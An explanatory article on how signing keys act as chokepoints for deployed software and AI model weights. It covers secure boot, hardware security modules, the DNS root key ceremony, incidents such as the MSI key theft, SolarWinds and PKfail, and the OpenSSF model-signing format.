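# Signing keys as chokepoints for deployed software and AI model weights

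## How a signature check decides what a device runs

Code signing attaches a digital signature to software so that recipients can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, define it as a cryptographic process that binds a verifiable producer identity to a specific artifact (any file a producer releases). Microsoft announced an early scheme, Authenticode, in June 1996 alongside Internet Explorer 3.0, and Linux distributions such as Debian built similar checks into their package systems. Today phones, PCs and cars receive signed software.

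These early schemes protected the person installing a program. Many devices now run only signed software. If a phone starts only an operating system that its maker has signed, the maker can use its signing key, the secret number used to make the signatures, to control what the phone starts long after the sale. Such a key is a chokepoint because every release needs a signature made with it and one party controls it. Whether the same mechanism can govern AI is a harder question, because an AI model consists largely of model weights, the numbers learned in training, which people can copy like any other file.

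### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A device can therefore compare 32-byte hashes instead of files of several gigabytes.

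A hash alone does not show where a file came from, because anyone who replaces the file on a server can also replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature provides that evidence using two mathematically linked numbers, called a key pair. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing a hash requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.

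In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key is a pair of numbers N and e. The private key is a number d, chosen so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time, gives back the original number. The signer computes s = h^d mod N from the hash h, and the verifier checks that s^e mod N = h. With toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 4 gives the signature 16, because 4^7 = 16,384 leaves remainder 16. The verifier computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves remainder 4, matching the hash. Real systems first pad the hash and use far larger numbers. Microsoft sets RSA with 2,048-bit keys and SHA-256 as the minimum for firmware on Windows PCs. An N of that size has more than 600 decimal digits, and nobody knows a feasible way to work out d without splitting N into its prime factors.

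The verifier still needs to know whose public key it is using. A certificate authority confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the signer to the key. A second authority may have certified the first, and so on up a chain. Brooke and Paige (2018) explain in *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* that browsers check whether a website's certificate is signed by a trusted root, possibly through intermediaries.

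The chain must end at a trust anchor, a public key or certificate that the verifier accepts without further proof. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, note that a trust anchor is only as trustworthy as the methods used to install, store and manage it. Whoever chooses the anchor chooses whose signatures count. IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2020), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, notes that a manufacturer may take on this role and "remain in full control" of updates to its products.

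### One update, from build to installation

Cooper and colleagues split the work among a developer, a signer and a verifier. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), the published successor to the IETF draft, describes the device's side. For a small connected device such as a thermostat, an update runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer compiles the source code into a firmware image, the file of machine code that the device will run, tests it and submits it for signing.
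2. The signer confirms that the developer has the authority to ask. The signing system hashes the image and puts the hash into a manifest, a short file that also identifies the type of device and carries a sequence number.
3. The signer signs the manifest with the private key, which usually sits inside a tamper-resistant hardware security module. Some organisations require two or more people to approve first.
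4. The manifest and image travel to the device over the internet, by radio or on a USB stick.
5. The device checks the signature against its trust anchor and confirms that this signer may update it. It hashes the image it received, compares the result with the hash in the manifest, and checks that the update fits this model and is newer than the running version.
6. The device stores the image and restarts. Its bootloader, the small program that runs first, verifies the image again before handing over control.

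Nobody has to trust the servers in the fourth step, because the fifth would reveal any tampering. That property is central to a dispute about whether signing is worthwhile. Software registries, from which developers download packages, have added publisher authentication, access control and audit logs. If a registry such as PyPI (for Python), npm (for JavaScript) or Hugging Face (for AI models) is secure, a plain checksum from it might seem enough.

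Kalu and Davis concede that signing can be redundant for a direct download from a hardened registry, but they argue that the registry's controls stop protecting a file once it leaves. Companies fetch packages through caching proxies, volunteers run mirrors, and staff carry files on removable media into networks with no outside connection. Kalu and Davis count the parties in each arrangement, from two when a producer hands software directly to a user to four when a mirror or cache sits behind a registry, and rate signing as more important as the count rises. They also doubt that registries are as secure as the objection assumes. Attackers broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, in 2013, and a server bug in 2016 left some of its packages open to replacement.

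The argument is sound but limited, because it rests on a trust model and past incidents rather than on any measurement of how often signature checks catch tampering. It also depends on somebody performing the check, and the studies that Kalu and Davis cite found uneven adoption of signing in open-source software. When a device performs the check and refuses whatever fails, signing not only lets users trust copies from different mirrors but also gives the key holder control over what the device runs, since a copy from any source still needs the key holder's signature.

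Apple approves each installation through its own server, instead of approving a release only once as a thermostat maker does. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, an iPhone that is about to update sends the server a list of measurements (hashes of each part to be installed), the chip's unique identifier and a nonce, a random number that prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The server compares the measurements with the versions Apple currently permits, adds the identifier and signs the result, which then works only on that phone. A nearby Mac can cache the update files, but the phone must still contact Apple to finish.

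### Checks at boot, at installation and at loading

An attacker could alter software after an update has been checked, so secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that an iPhone's processor first runs code from the Boot ROM, memory that nobody can rewrite after Apple makes the chip. The Boot ROM also contains Apple's root public key, the trust anchor, which the code uses to verify a bootloader called iBoot before running it. iBoot then verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system. If iBoot fails its check, the phone enters a recovery mode and the user has to restore it from a computer.

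Android devices follow the same pattern but handle large file systems differently. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, the device reads small partitions whole and hashes them. For file systems too large to fit in memory, it uses a hash tree, which contains hashes of small blocks, then hashes of those hashes, up to a single root hash that the signature covers. The device can then check each block when loading it.

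PCs use a standard called UEFI Secure Boot to check programs at startup. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware first compares a boot program with a deny list of certificates and hashes, and blocks it if it matches. Otherwise, the program runs only if it matches an allow list. A Key Exchange Key authorises changes to both lists, and a single Platform Key authorises changes to the Key Exchange Keys. On a typical new PC, the system vendor sets the Platform Key, while both the vendor and Microsoft hold Key Exchange Keys. Microsoft can therefore change which boot programs run on a machine made by another company.

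Once the kernel is running, it can extend the check to apps. Apple requires all executable code, including apps from other developers, to be signed with an Apple-issued certificate, according to its *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. The iPhone also checks each page of executable memory as it loads, to catch changes made after installation, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. On Linux, whoever configures the kernel has more choice over how strict the check is. For modules, the pieces of code that extend a running kernel, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility* describes a restrictive mode that requires a valid signature and a permissive mode that loads unsigned modules but marks the kernel as "tainted".

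All of these checks can accept an old release with a known vulnerability, because its signature remains valid. An attacker who briefly controls an Android phone could install an older, vulnerable version that the maker signed, restart into it, and exploit the vulnerability to gain permanent control. Rollback protection prevents this. The device records in tamper-evident storage the lowest version it may run, and refuses anything lower. Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* requires this feature for verified boot. Apple achieves a similar result by no longer signing old versions.

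The protection restricts owners as well as attackers. The news site Android Authority reported that Pixel 10 series phones with Google's May 2026 update could no longer boot older Android 16 builds. An owner who dislikes the update cannot go back to an earlier build, even though Google's signature on that build is still genuine.

### Three powers and four conditions

A party that controls a signing key can *block* a release from running by withholding the signature, or *alter* a release by signing a changed version so that devices accept it. The key can also help the party *compel* a release, which means forcing it to be made or installed, but the key is rarely enough on its own. Someone must also control delivery or have authority over the people who write the software. Installation is easier to force on devices that update themselves. Moran expects connected household and industrial devices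 to update without user involvement, and expects laptops and similar devices to take account of the user's consent.

Adding key holders makes it harder to block a release and easier to alter one. If a device accepts a signature from any of five parties, all five must refuse to sign in order to block a release, but any one of them can get an altered release accepted. Someone who steals a key can also get an altered release accepted, but can't use the key to block one. The name on a certificate matters little here, as the flaw known as PKFail showed. Vendors shipped PCs with test certificates still installed, and outsiders could get past Secure Boot because some of the matching private keys had leaked.

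A signing key becomes a chokepoint when the device enforces the signature check, the user cannot replace the trust anchor, few parties can sign, and the code cannot be run any other way. Locked phones, servers and downloaded AI models differ widely in which of these conditions they meet.

| Condition | Locked iPhone | Linux server with the owner's keys | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
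| Check enforced | Yes, from the Boot ROM on | Yes, while the owner leaves it on | Only if the user's software checks |
| User cannot replace the trust anchor | Yes | No | No |
| Few parties can sign | Yes | Yes, and the owner picks them | No |
| No other route | Nearly | No | No |

The iPhone comes closest to meeting all four. MIT's course notes on iPhone security, *Case Study* (2023), give both security and business reasons for the design. It keeps malicious systems off the phone, and it stops owners from installing a customised system that would escape Apple's rules on apps. Outside the European Union, apps must come from Apple's store. The remaining way around these restrictions is to break the phone's security. The checkra1n exploit did this using bugs in the Boot ROM's USB code, which Apple could not repair on phones already sold, but the owner had to run the exploit again each time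 the phone started.

A locked device does not necessarily meet the second condition. Google's Pixel phones let owners install their own key, an option that Android Open Source Project's *Device state* leaves to each manufacturer. The phone then boots systems signed with either key and shows a warning when it uses the owner's. An owner can also turn enforcement off by unlocking the phone, which erases the data on it. Google's key on a Pixel is a strong default, but an owner with some skill can get around it.

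On the server, the owner replaces the factory keys and decides which boot programs to sign. The owner then controls the chokepoint, which constrains both intruders and the owner's own staff. SecurityWeek reported in 2020 that the NSA recommended customising Secure Boot rather than disabling it, and that organisations that customise it might have to sign their own boot files and drivers. On a server with factory settings, Linux usually starts through Shim, a small program signed under a Microsoft certificate, so Microsoft's decisions affect machines that don't run a Microsoft operating system. The owner can still switch Secure Boot off by hand. *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, from fwupd, a project that distributes firmware updates for Linux, mentions this option but says security-minded users are likely to dislike it.

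An open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, meets none of these conditions. The weights are data, and the program that loads them runs on the user's machine under the user's control. If that program checked a signature, the user could change its trust anchor, delete the check or use another program. Anyone can modify the weights and publish the result under a new key. Hugging Face can stop distributing its copy without a signing key, but mirrors and private copies remain. The developer's signature still lets users check that a copy is genuine, but it gives the developer no control over users who don't care, unless the hardware requires its own signature.

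### What a valid signature does not prove

According to Cooper and colleagues, a signature identifies who controlled the code when it was signed and shows that nobody has modified it since. It does not show that the code is safe. For example, GRUB, a bootloader that many Linux systems use, had a flaw called BootHole that let an attacker run arbitrary code using a malformed configuration file. The vulnerable copies had valid signatures, so Secure Boot accepted them until the deny list included them.

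A signature also does not show that a program matches its source code. In the XcodeGhost case, somebody altered Xcode, the tool that turns source code into iPhone apps, and distributed the altered version through mirrors in China. Developers who used it unknowingly produced apps containing malware that was not in their source code. The apps passed Apple's review. The altered Xcode added the malware before the apps were signed, so the signature covered the malware along with the rest of the file.

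The last gap is that the check doesn't test whether the key's owner consented to the signature. The RSA check takes in a hash, a signature and a public key, none of which depends on why the signer acted. A device will therefore install software signed by a thief with a stolen key or by a company under a court order.

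## Who can produce a signature and how keys are guarded

Far more people can usually get a file signed than hold the signing key, which is a secret number. People without the key only need to get its holder, or the machine that contains it, to sign a file of their choosing. For example, a company may keep its key in a sealed device that nobody can copy it from, while every developer on a project can start the automated job that sends files to that device.

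In September 2026, attackers obtained valid certificates for Google and YouTube web addresses without stealing any certificate authority's key. According to Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks*, they had compromised the registries that run the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and they changed the records for selected names under those domains. Certificate authorities use such records to test whether an applicant controls a domain. The changed records let the attackers pass this test, so Let's Encrypt signed 11 certificates and ZeroSSL signed one. Google saw no indication that anyone had broken into either authority. The authorities had revoked all 12 certificates by 1 October.

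Other attackers used a similar method to spread malware, according to an account by the security company Curator relayed in CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026). They diverted internet traffic meant for Softaculous, which makes the server-management platform Virtualizor, and obtained a valid certificate for the company's domains. They then sent a malicious Virtualizor update to some customers. A website certificate authenticates a connection, so it offers no protection once an attacker has a valid one. A separate signature on the update file, made with a key kept away from the server, could have stopped the attack. CNews does not report whether Softaculous used such a signature.

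### From a developer's request to a signature

A software release passes through several hands before anyone signs it, and each of them can cause a bad signature in a different way.

| Who or what | How it can cause an unwanted signature | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Submits harmful code as part of a routine change | Review by a second developer |
| Build system | Adds code during compilation, after the review | A second build on a separate machine |
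| Approver | Approves a bad release, or loses the password that lets an intruder approve it | A second approver |
| Operator of the signing device | Sends the device the hash of a different file | Two-person access, and a log to compare with the releases |
| Administrator | Changes the approval rules or copies a key from a server | Separate administrators, and a key that cannot leave its device |

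Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) review 76 defences for the software supply chain in *SoK* and argue that the usual diagrams miss these routes. A dependency graph shows which packages a program includes, so it stays the same if an intruder takes over a build machine and inserts code while it compiles the program. They therefore propose a model that also records who authorised each step and which machine carried it out.

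Approval is also a weak point in their model, because no later check can distinguish an intruder who has an approver's credentials from the approver. They note that in some projects, misconfigured workflows on GitHub, a site where developers store code and run automated jobs, have let code from strangers trigger publication without approval, tests or review.

### Hardware security modules

A program that signs with a key stored on an ordinary server has to load the key into memory, where an administrator can read it. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) addresses this problem for a server that modifies and re-signs Linux packages. According to the paper, signing keys of major Linux distributions have leaked, affecting millions of users. The server runs its signing program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the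 processor that isolates code from the machine's owner. This made processing the packages about 1.18 times slower on average.

Most organisations with valuable keys use a hardware security module (HSM) instead. The HSM generates the key pair internally, gives out the public key, and signs the hashes that authorised callers send it. The private key leaves only in encrypted form, for backup. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a volunteer who helps oversee one such key, explains that an HSM can destroy the key automatically when it detects tampering.

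A hardware security module (HSM) greatly limits what an intruder can do with a signing key. An intruder who copies a key can use it anywhere, possibly for years, and the owner may never notice. An intruder who takes over a server connected to an HSM can request signatures only while the access lasts, and the HSM can log every request. During that time, however, the intruder may be able to get any file signed, because the HSM receives a 32-byte hash that doesn't show whether the file is a security fix or malware. Some HSMs can require several people to approve a request first, but those people can't judge it either unless they have another way to find out what the hash represents.

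If the only HSM breaks, its owner can no longer sign anything, and devices in the field will refuse every new release. Owners therefore keep backups, each of which they have to guard as carefully as the original.

### Offline roots, subordinate keys and dual control

A company that releases software every day needs a key that its systems can reach every day, which exposes the key to anyone who breaks into those systems. Companies usually compromise by using two levels of keys. The root key stays in an HSM without a network connection, and devices store its public half as their trust anchor. A few times a year, staff use the root key to certify subordinate keys that they use for daily signing and that expire after a few months or years.

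If a thief steals a subordinate key, the owner can certify a new one without changing the trust anchor in any device. The thief can still sign altered releases that devices will accept until the old certificate expires or the devices receive notice of its revocation, so a shorter certificate lifetime limits the damage. A stolen root key is much worse because the devices have no higher key that could certify a replacement.

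Root keys therefore get stricter human controls. Under dual control, a sensitive act requires two people, each with something the other lacks, such as one of the two keys to a safe. In a key ceremony, staff generate or use the root key by following a written script in front of witnesses and cameras.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers look up these names for users, and a system of signatures called DNSSEC lets them detect forged answers. A resolver checks a chain of keys that ends at a single trust anchor, the root key. This key does not sign software, but its operator publishes the rules for guarding it in unusual detail.

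Two organisations divide the signing. Verisign, a company that runs large domain registries, holds the subordinate key and signs the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org and .jp. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, holds the root key through a function called IANA. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) limits the root key to signing the list of current keys and proving that the operator holds it. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days.

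IANA keeps the key in HSMs at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Ondřej Filip's slides about the ceremonies describe two groups of seven volunteers called Crypto Officers, one for each site. Four ceremonies take place each year, alternating between the sites, and at least three officers attend each one. ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) also lists seven Recovery Key Share Holders, which brings the total to 21 volunteers. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN or Verisign.

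A routine ceremony runs roughly as follows.

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys it wants signed for the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
2. Staff, officers, auditors and sometimes guests gather in the ceremony room. In the original design, which Schlyter (2010), in *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies*, set out, the administrator could enter the inner rooms only with a witness.
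3. The officers open their safe-deposit boxes, which contain smart cards. Each box needs two keys, the officer's own and one that the administrator keeps.
4. Staff take an HSM out of its safe and switch it on. It becomes active only after three of the seven officers' cards have gone in, one at a time, and enough officers must stay in the room for as long as it remains active.
5. The operator confirms that the request really came from Verisign, and the HSM signs the lists of keys.
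6. Staff shut the HSM down and return the equipment to the safes in sealed, numbered bags.

On 30 April, participants in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) in Culpeper signed Verisign's keys for the third quarter of 2026 and destroyed two HSMs. IANA broadcast the ceremony live.

The recovery holders protect against a different danger, the loss of every working HSM. The safes at both sites hold encrypted backups of the root key. Each recovery holder keeps a smart card with one share of the key that decrypts those backups, and any five of the seven holders can reconstruct that key. They do not have the backups, so even all seven together could not sign anything without getting into one of the buildings.

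The officers have less power than their title suggests. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, an officer looks after a key to a deposit box. The smart card stays in the box, inside a building that the operator runs. The policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every card, so someone who could open the safes and break into three boxes would not need the officers. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if officers cannot travel, they may send in their keys, or the operator may drill the boxes open while filming.

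The main protection against an operator that decided to act alone is therefore evidence, because drilled locks, broken seals and gaps in the recordings would be hard to hide from the officers and auditors. IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, for the period ending in November 2025. The arrangement makes it difficult to alter the list of keys secretly. The officers would also find it difficult to block a signature, because five of the seven at one site would have to stay away, and IANA could still use the other site or drill the locks.

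The ceremony does not cover what Verisign signs before the next one. Verisign could technically use a subordinate key, whose approval the officers witnessed months earlier, to sign a root zone that sends all queries for a country's domain to different servers. A software company that guards its root key carefully faces the same risk, because the people who run its daily signing system can make it produce signatures that every device will accept.

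### Replacing the root key in October 2026

IANA replaced the root key on schedule on 11 October 2026, for only the second time since it began signing the root zone in 2010. ICANN says an upgrade to new HSMs made a new key necessary. The policy sets different backup methods for the two makes of HSM it covers, which suggests that the old key could not be moved across because a key that leaves one maker's devices only in that maker's encrypted format is hard to load into another's.

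Resolvers needed time to adopt the new trust anchor. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new public key first appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before the switch. Resolvers that update automatically had to observe it for 30 days before trusting it. By July 2026, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their status to ICANN had adopted it.

ICANN announced on 15 October that the key replacement had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no large outages in the first days. One administrator reported that mail had stopped on servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key.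 IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Replacing the key in an emergency would be much harder. In the automatic update, the old key signs the new one, so a thief with the old key could sign a false one in the same way. Operators would have to distribute the new trust anchor through software updates or by hand, without 21 months to prepare. Phone and PC makers face the same problem when someone steals a key at the top of their chains.

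### Stolen keys: Nvidia and MSI

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the chip maker Nvidia and later published stolen files, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because Microsoft makes exceptions for older drivers. Within days, security researchers found malware signed with the stolen certificates, including versions of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords.

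Nvidia had no further use for its expired keys, but thieves could still use them. Keeping the keys in an HSM would have prevented the thieves from copying them, as would destroying the keys when they were no longer needed. Under the DNS policy, a root key counts as expired thirty days after the operator stops using it, and staff must destroy every copy at the next ceremony at each site.

The theft from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards, did more lasting damage. A ransomware group called Money Message attacked the company in the spring of 2023 and published the stolen files in May. Binarly, a firmware security company, found that the files included firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for more than 100. Boot Guard makes the processor check the first piece of firmware it runs. Its trust anchor is a hash that the manufacturer burns permanently into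 the chipset, so MSI could not replace it on PCs it had already sold. An attacker with the key still needs a way to write firmware to the victim's machine, but that firmware will then pass the check for as long as the machine lasts.

MSI's case is a strong argument for offline storage. Motherboards receive only a few firmware updates a year, so fetching an HSM from a safe for each one would have been a small inconvenience. Using a separate key for each product would not have prevented the theft but would have limited the harm if the thieves had found only some of the keys.

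### A shared test key: PKfail

Attackers could exploit PKfail, the Secure Boot flaw that Binarly disclosed in July 2024, without breaking into a PC maker. The flaw involved test certificates containing sample Platform Keys that American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to PC makers, gave its customers for trials. The certificates were marked "DO NOT TRUST", but Binarly listed more than 800 products that shipped with one. The affected firmware dated from 2012 to June 2024.

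One of the private keys appeared in a public GitHub repository in December 2022, in a file protected by a four-character password. The key matched more than 200 models of computer from makers including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro. An attacker with the key and administrator access to one of these machines could add a malicious boot program to the allow list and start it with Secure Boot still on.

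American Megatrends meant its customers to have the key, so protecting it better at the company would not have solved the problem. Each manufacturer needed to generate its own Platform Key, preferably in an HSM at a witnessed ceremony, and to test finished products for leftover sample certificates. The test takes little effort, because a program can read the certificate from a firmware image and reject the image if the certificate contains the warning.

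### Safe keys and compromised builds: SolarWinds and OpenAI

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Intruders who had entered the company's systems by 2019 installed malware on the machine that built Orion. The malware waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, and restored the original when the build finished. SolarWinds then signed the compromised build with its own key, as it did every release.

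Customers began receiving the altered updates in March 2020, and the security company FireEye discovered the back door that December. Up to 18,000 customers had installed it, but the intruders exploited only a small share of them. In February 2021 the White House put the number exploited at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

The intruders did not need to steal the signing key, so an HSM would not have stopped them. A second approver would probably not have noticed anything either, because the source code that developers reviewed was clean. Building the program again on a separate machine, under different administrators, and comparing the two results before signing would have forced the intruders to compromise both machines. This comparison requires a build process that always gives the same output from the same source.

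OpenAI nearly lost a signing key through its build system in 2026. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that on 31 March an automated job on GitHub downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. The job was part of the signing process for OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex, and had access to the signing certificate. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios, reports that hackers had hijacked a developer's account to publish two infected versions of the library. Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group.

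OpenAI blames the job's configuration, which referred to a component by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, and set no minimum age for new packages. A delay of a few days might have kept the infected version out. An HSM would have prevented the malicious code from copying the key, but the code could still have requested signatures while the job was running. Moving the signing step to a machine that never runs outside code would have kept the library away from the key, though that machine could still have signed an infected build.

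OpenAI concluded from the timing and order of the job's steps that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate. It found no altered software and no misuse, but it still replaced the certificate and stopped new notarisations under the old one. Notarisation is a separate approval that Apple gives to Mac apps. By default, macOS blocks new apps that lack it, so a thief with only the certificate would have struggled to pass off a fake app. OpenAI scheduled the full revocation for 8 May, about four weeks after its announcement, because revoking the certificate at once could have blocked new downloads and first launches of its older apps.

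## Signing model weights and the code that serves them

AI models change hands more often than most programs. Google (2025) describes three stages: one team trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and the adapted model goes into an application. Different companies may handle each stage and pass the files along through hubs such as Hugging Face and Google's Kaggle. Tampering along the way is hard to notice. In *Signing the Future* (2026), published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, explains that nobody can tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights, and users find out only when they run it. He mentions Llama models on Hugging Face that came from security researchers instead of Meta, and interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy from which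 training restarts.

Maruseac's group maintains OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), an open format that applies code signing to model files.

### Hashing the files and signing the list

A model usually consists of several files. The weights are the largest, and the others include a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns against signing each file separately because the files could end up mismatched. For example, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one version with a genuine tokenizer from another. Every signature would be valid, but the model would produce nonsense. OMS therefore uses one signature for all the files.

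1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's directory. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and any certificate in a separate file, often named model.sig, and leaves the model files unchanged.
5. The publisher uploads the model and the signature file.
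6. On the user's machine, a verification program checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose a model has three files and somebody alters a single number in the weights after the publisher signs them. The verification program would find the following. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on disk | Match |
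|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 5be1…90c4 | 5be1…90c4 | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | a07c…1d3f | a07c…1d3f | Yes |
| model.safetensors (the weights) | 93f2…7ab8 | e64d…02c9 | No |

One mismatch is enough for the whole model to fail verification. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match it. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be mathematically valid, and the program would reject it only because the user had specified whose signature to expect. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the OMS reference software, there is no sensible default for the expected signer. A user who copies that identity from the attacker's download page gets no protection.

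CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the signature after download and again just before loading the model into memory. The second check takes time because the program has to read every file again. A disk that reads 2 GB per second would need more than a minute to read the copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Nvidia's catalogue lists at 131 GB.

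### Who can sign under each key option

OMS specifies the format of the signature file but lets the publisher choose the key. In the simplest option, the publisher signs with its own private key, which can be stored in a hardware security module, and users need a trustworthy way to get the public key.

A company can instead sign with a key covered by its own certificate, as Nvidia does for the models it publishes. Under the instructions in Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An intruder who took over that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A new user would not notice, though the check would fail for anyone who had saved the certificate earlier. Nvidia's signature on Meta's Llama 3.1 also shows only that the copy came from Nvidia, because Nvidia's certificate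 does not identify Meta.

OpenSSF recommends a third option, an open-source service called Sigstore, which saves publishers from having to protect a signing key for years. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a token, a short statement from that company confirming who logged in. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking the key to the account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, so users can later confirm that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

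A thief gains little from a key that expires so quickly, but can get a new certificate by taking over the publisher's account. The company that runs the login service could issue a token in a publisher's name, or suspend the publisher's account, which would block new signatures until the publisher persuades users to accept a different identity. Sigstore's certificate authority could certify a false key for any account. Users of the public service trust that authority through a root that five keyholders signed in 2021 (Nesbitt 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a software flaw that undermined the short key lifetimes by turning one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

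Many publishers sign through an automated job, and the certificate then names the job instead of a person. A certificate for a GitHub job includes the address of the file that defines the job. Anyone who can change that file may be able to sign a model without anybody's password. The malicious Axios library got close to OpenAI's signing certificate through a job of this kind.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but runs its own login service, so it doesn't need Google, GitHub or Microsoft to confirm its identity. Other companies can run a private copy of the entire Sigstore system. Both remove an outside party that could block or impersonate the publisher, and both give the company's own administrators more power.

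OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that makes signing more convenient for individual authors. Authors upload their models as usual, and Kaggle signs them automatically. Kaggle acts as the login service and controls which users may sign for an organisation. It later checks the signatures and shows a "signed" status.

Model signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model if the author signs before uploading and users check the author's identity themselves. CoSAI claims that signing eliminates this risk completely, but that isn't true of Kaggle's prototype, in which the hub confirms the author's identity, requests the certificate and stores the files. Such a hub could sign an altered model in the author's name, and the author would have to find the unexpected entry in Sigstore's log to detect it.

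| Key option | Who could get an altered model accepted | Who could block a new signature |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's private key | Anyone who controls the key | Whoever controls every copy of the key |
| Company certificate | The company's signing staff, or the authority that certifies its keys | The company, or that authority by refusing to renew |
| Sigstore with an outside login | The account holder, the login company or Sigstore's authority | The login company or Sigstore's authority |
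| Signing by the hub at upload | The hub, or someone who takes over the author's account | The hub or Sigstore's authority |

These powers affect only users who check signatures. A publisher who loses an account can sign again with an ordinary key, and users, unlike owners of locked phones, can change which signer they expect with one setting.

### Adoption from 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue, shortly before the reference software was finished. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's first stable release on 4 April. The release caused compatibility problems for some early adopters who had already built on a test format. On 25 June, the same developers published the format as a separate specification, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens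 and colleagues, 2025), so that programmers could write compatible tools in languages other than Python.

CoSAI recommended the format in a paper it approved on 29 September 2025. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and the AI company Cohere adopted model signing in the preceding quarter, though IBM calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Version 1.1.1 of the software, from October 2025, was still labeled "alpha".

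The available evidence suggests that most published models remain outside the scheme. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had more than two million models in April 2026 and that many repositories give limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. Neither OpenSSF nor CoSAI gives a figure for how many users check signatures.

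In July 2026 Maruseac said version 1.2 would come out soon and his group was still designing version 2. He hoped PyTorch and JAX, two widely used frameworks for running models, might one day block any model that fails its check from loading. He also wanted to add checks to tools such as Ollama, which download a model automatically the first time a user runs it.

Version 2 would let a publisher sign statements about a model as well as the identity of its files, such as that the model scored a certain result on a test or is a compressed copy of another model. A long chain of changes like compression could produce dozens of signature files, so the developers want to combine the statements in one file. Their first proposal put each signature on its own line, but someone could delete an unwelcome line without affecting the others.

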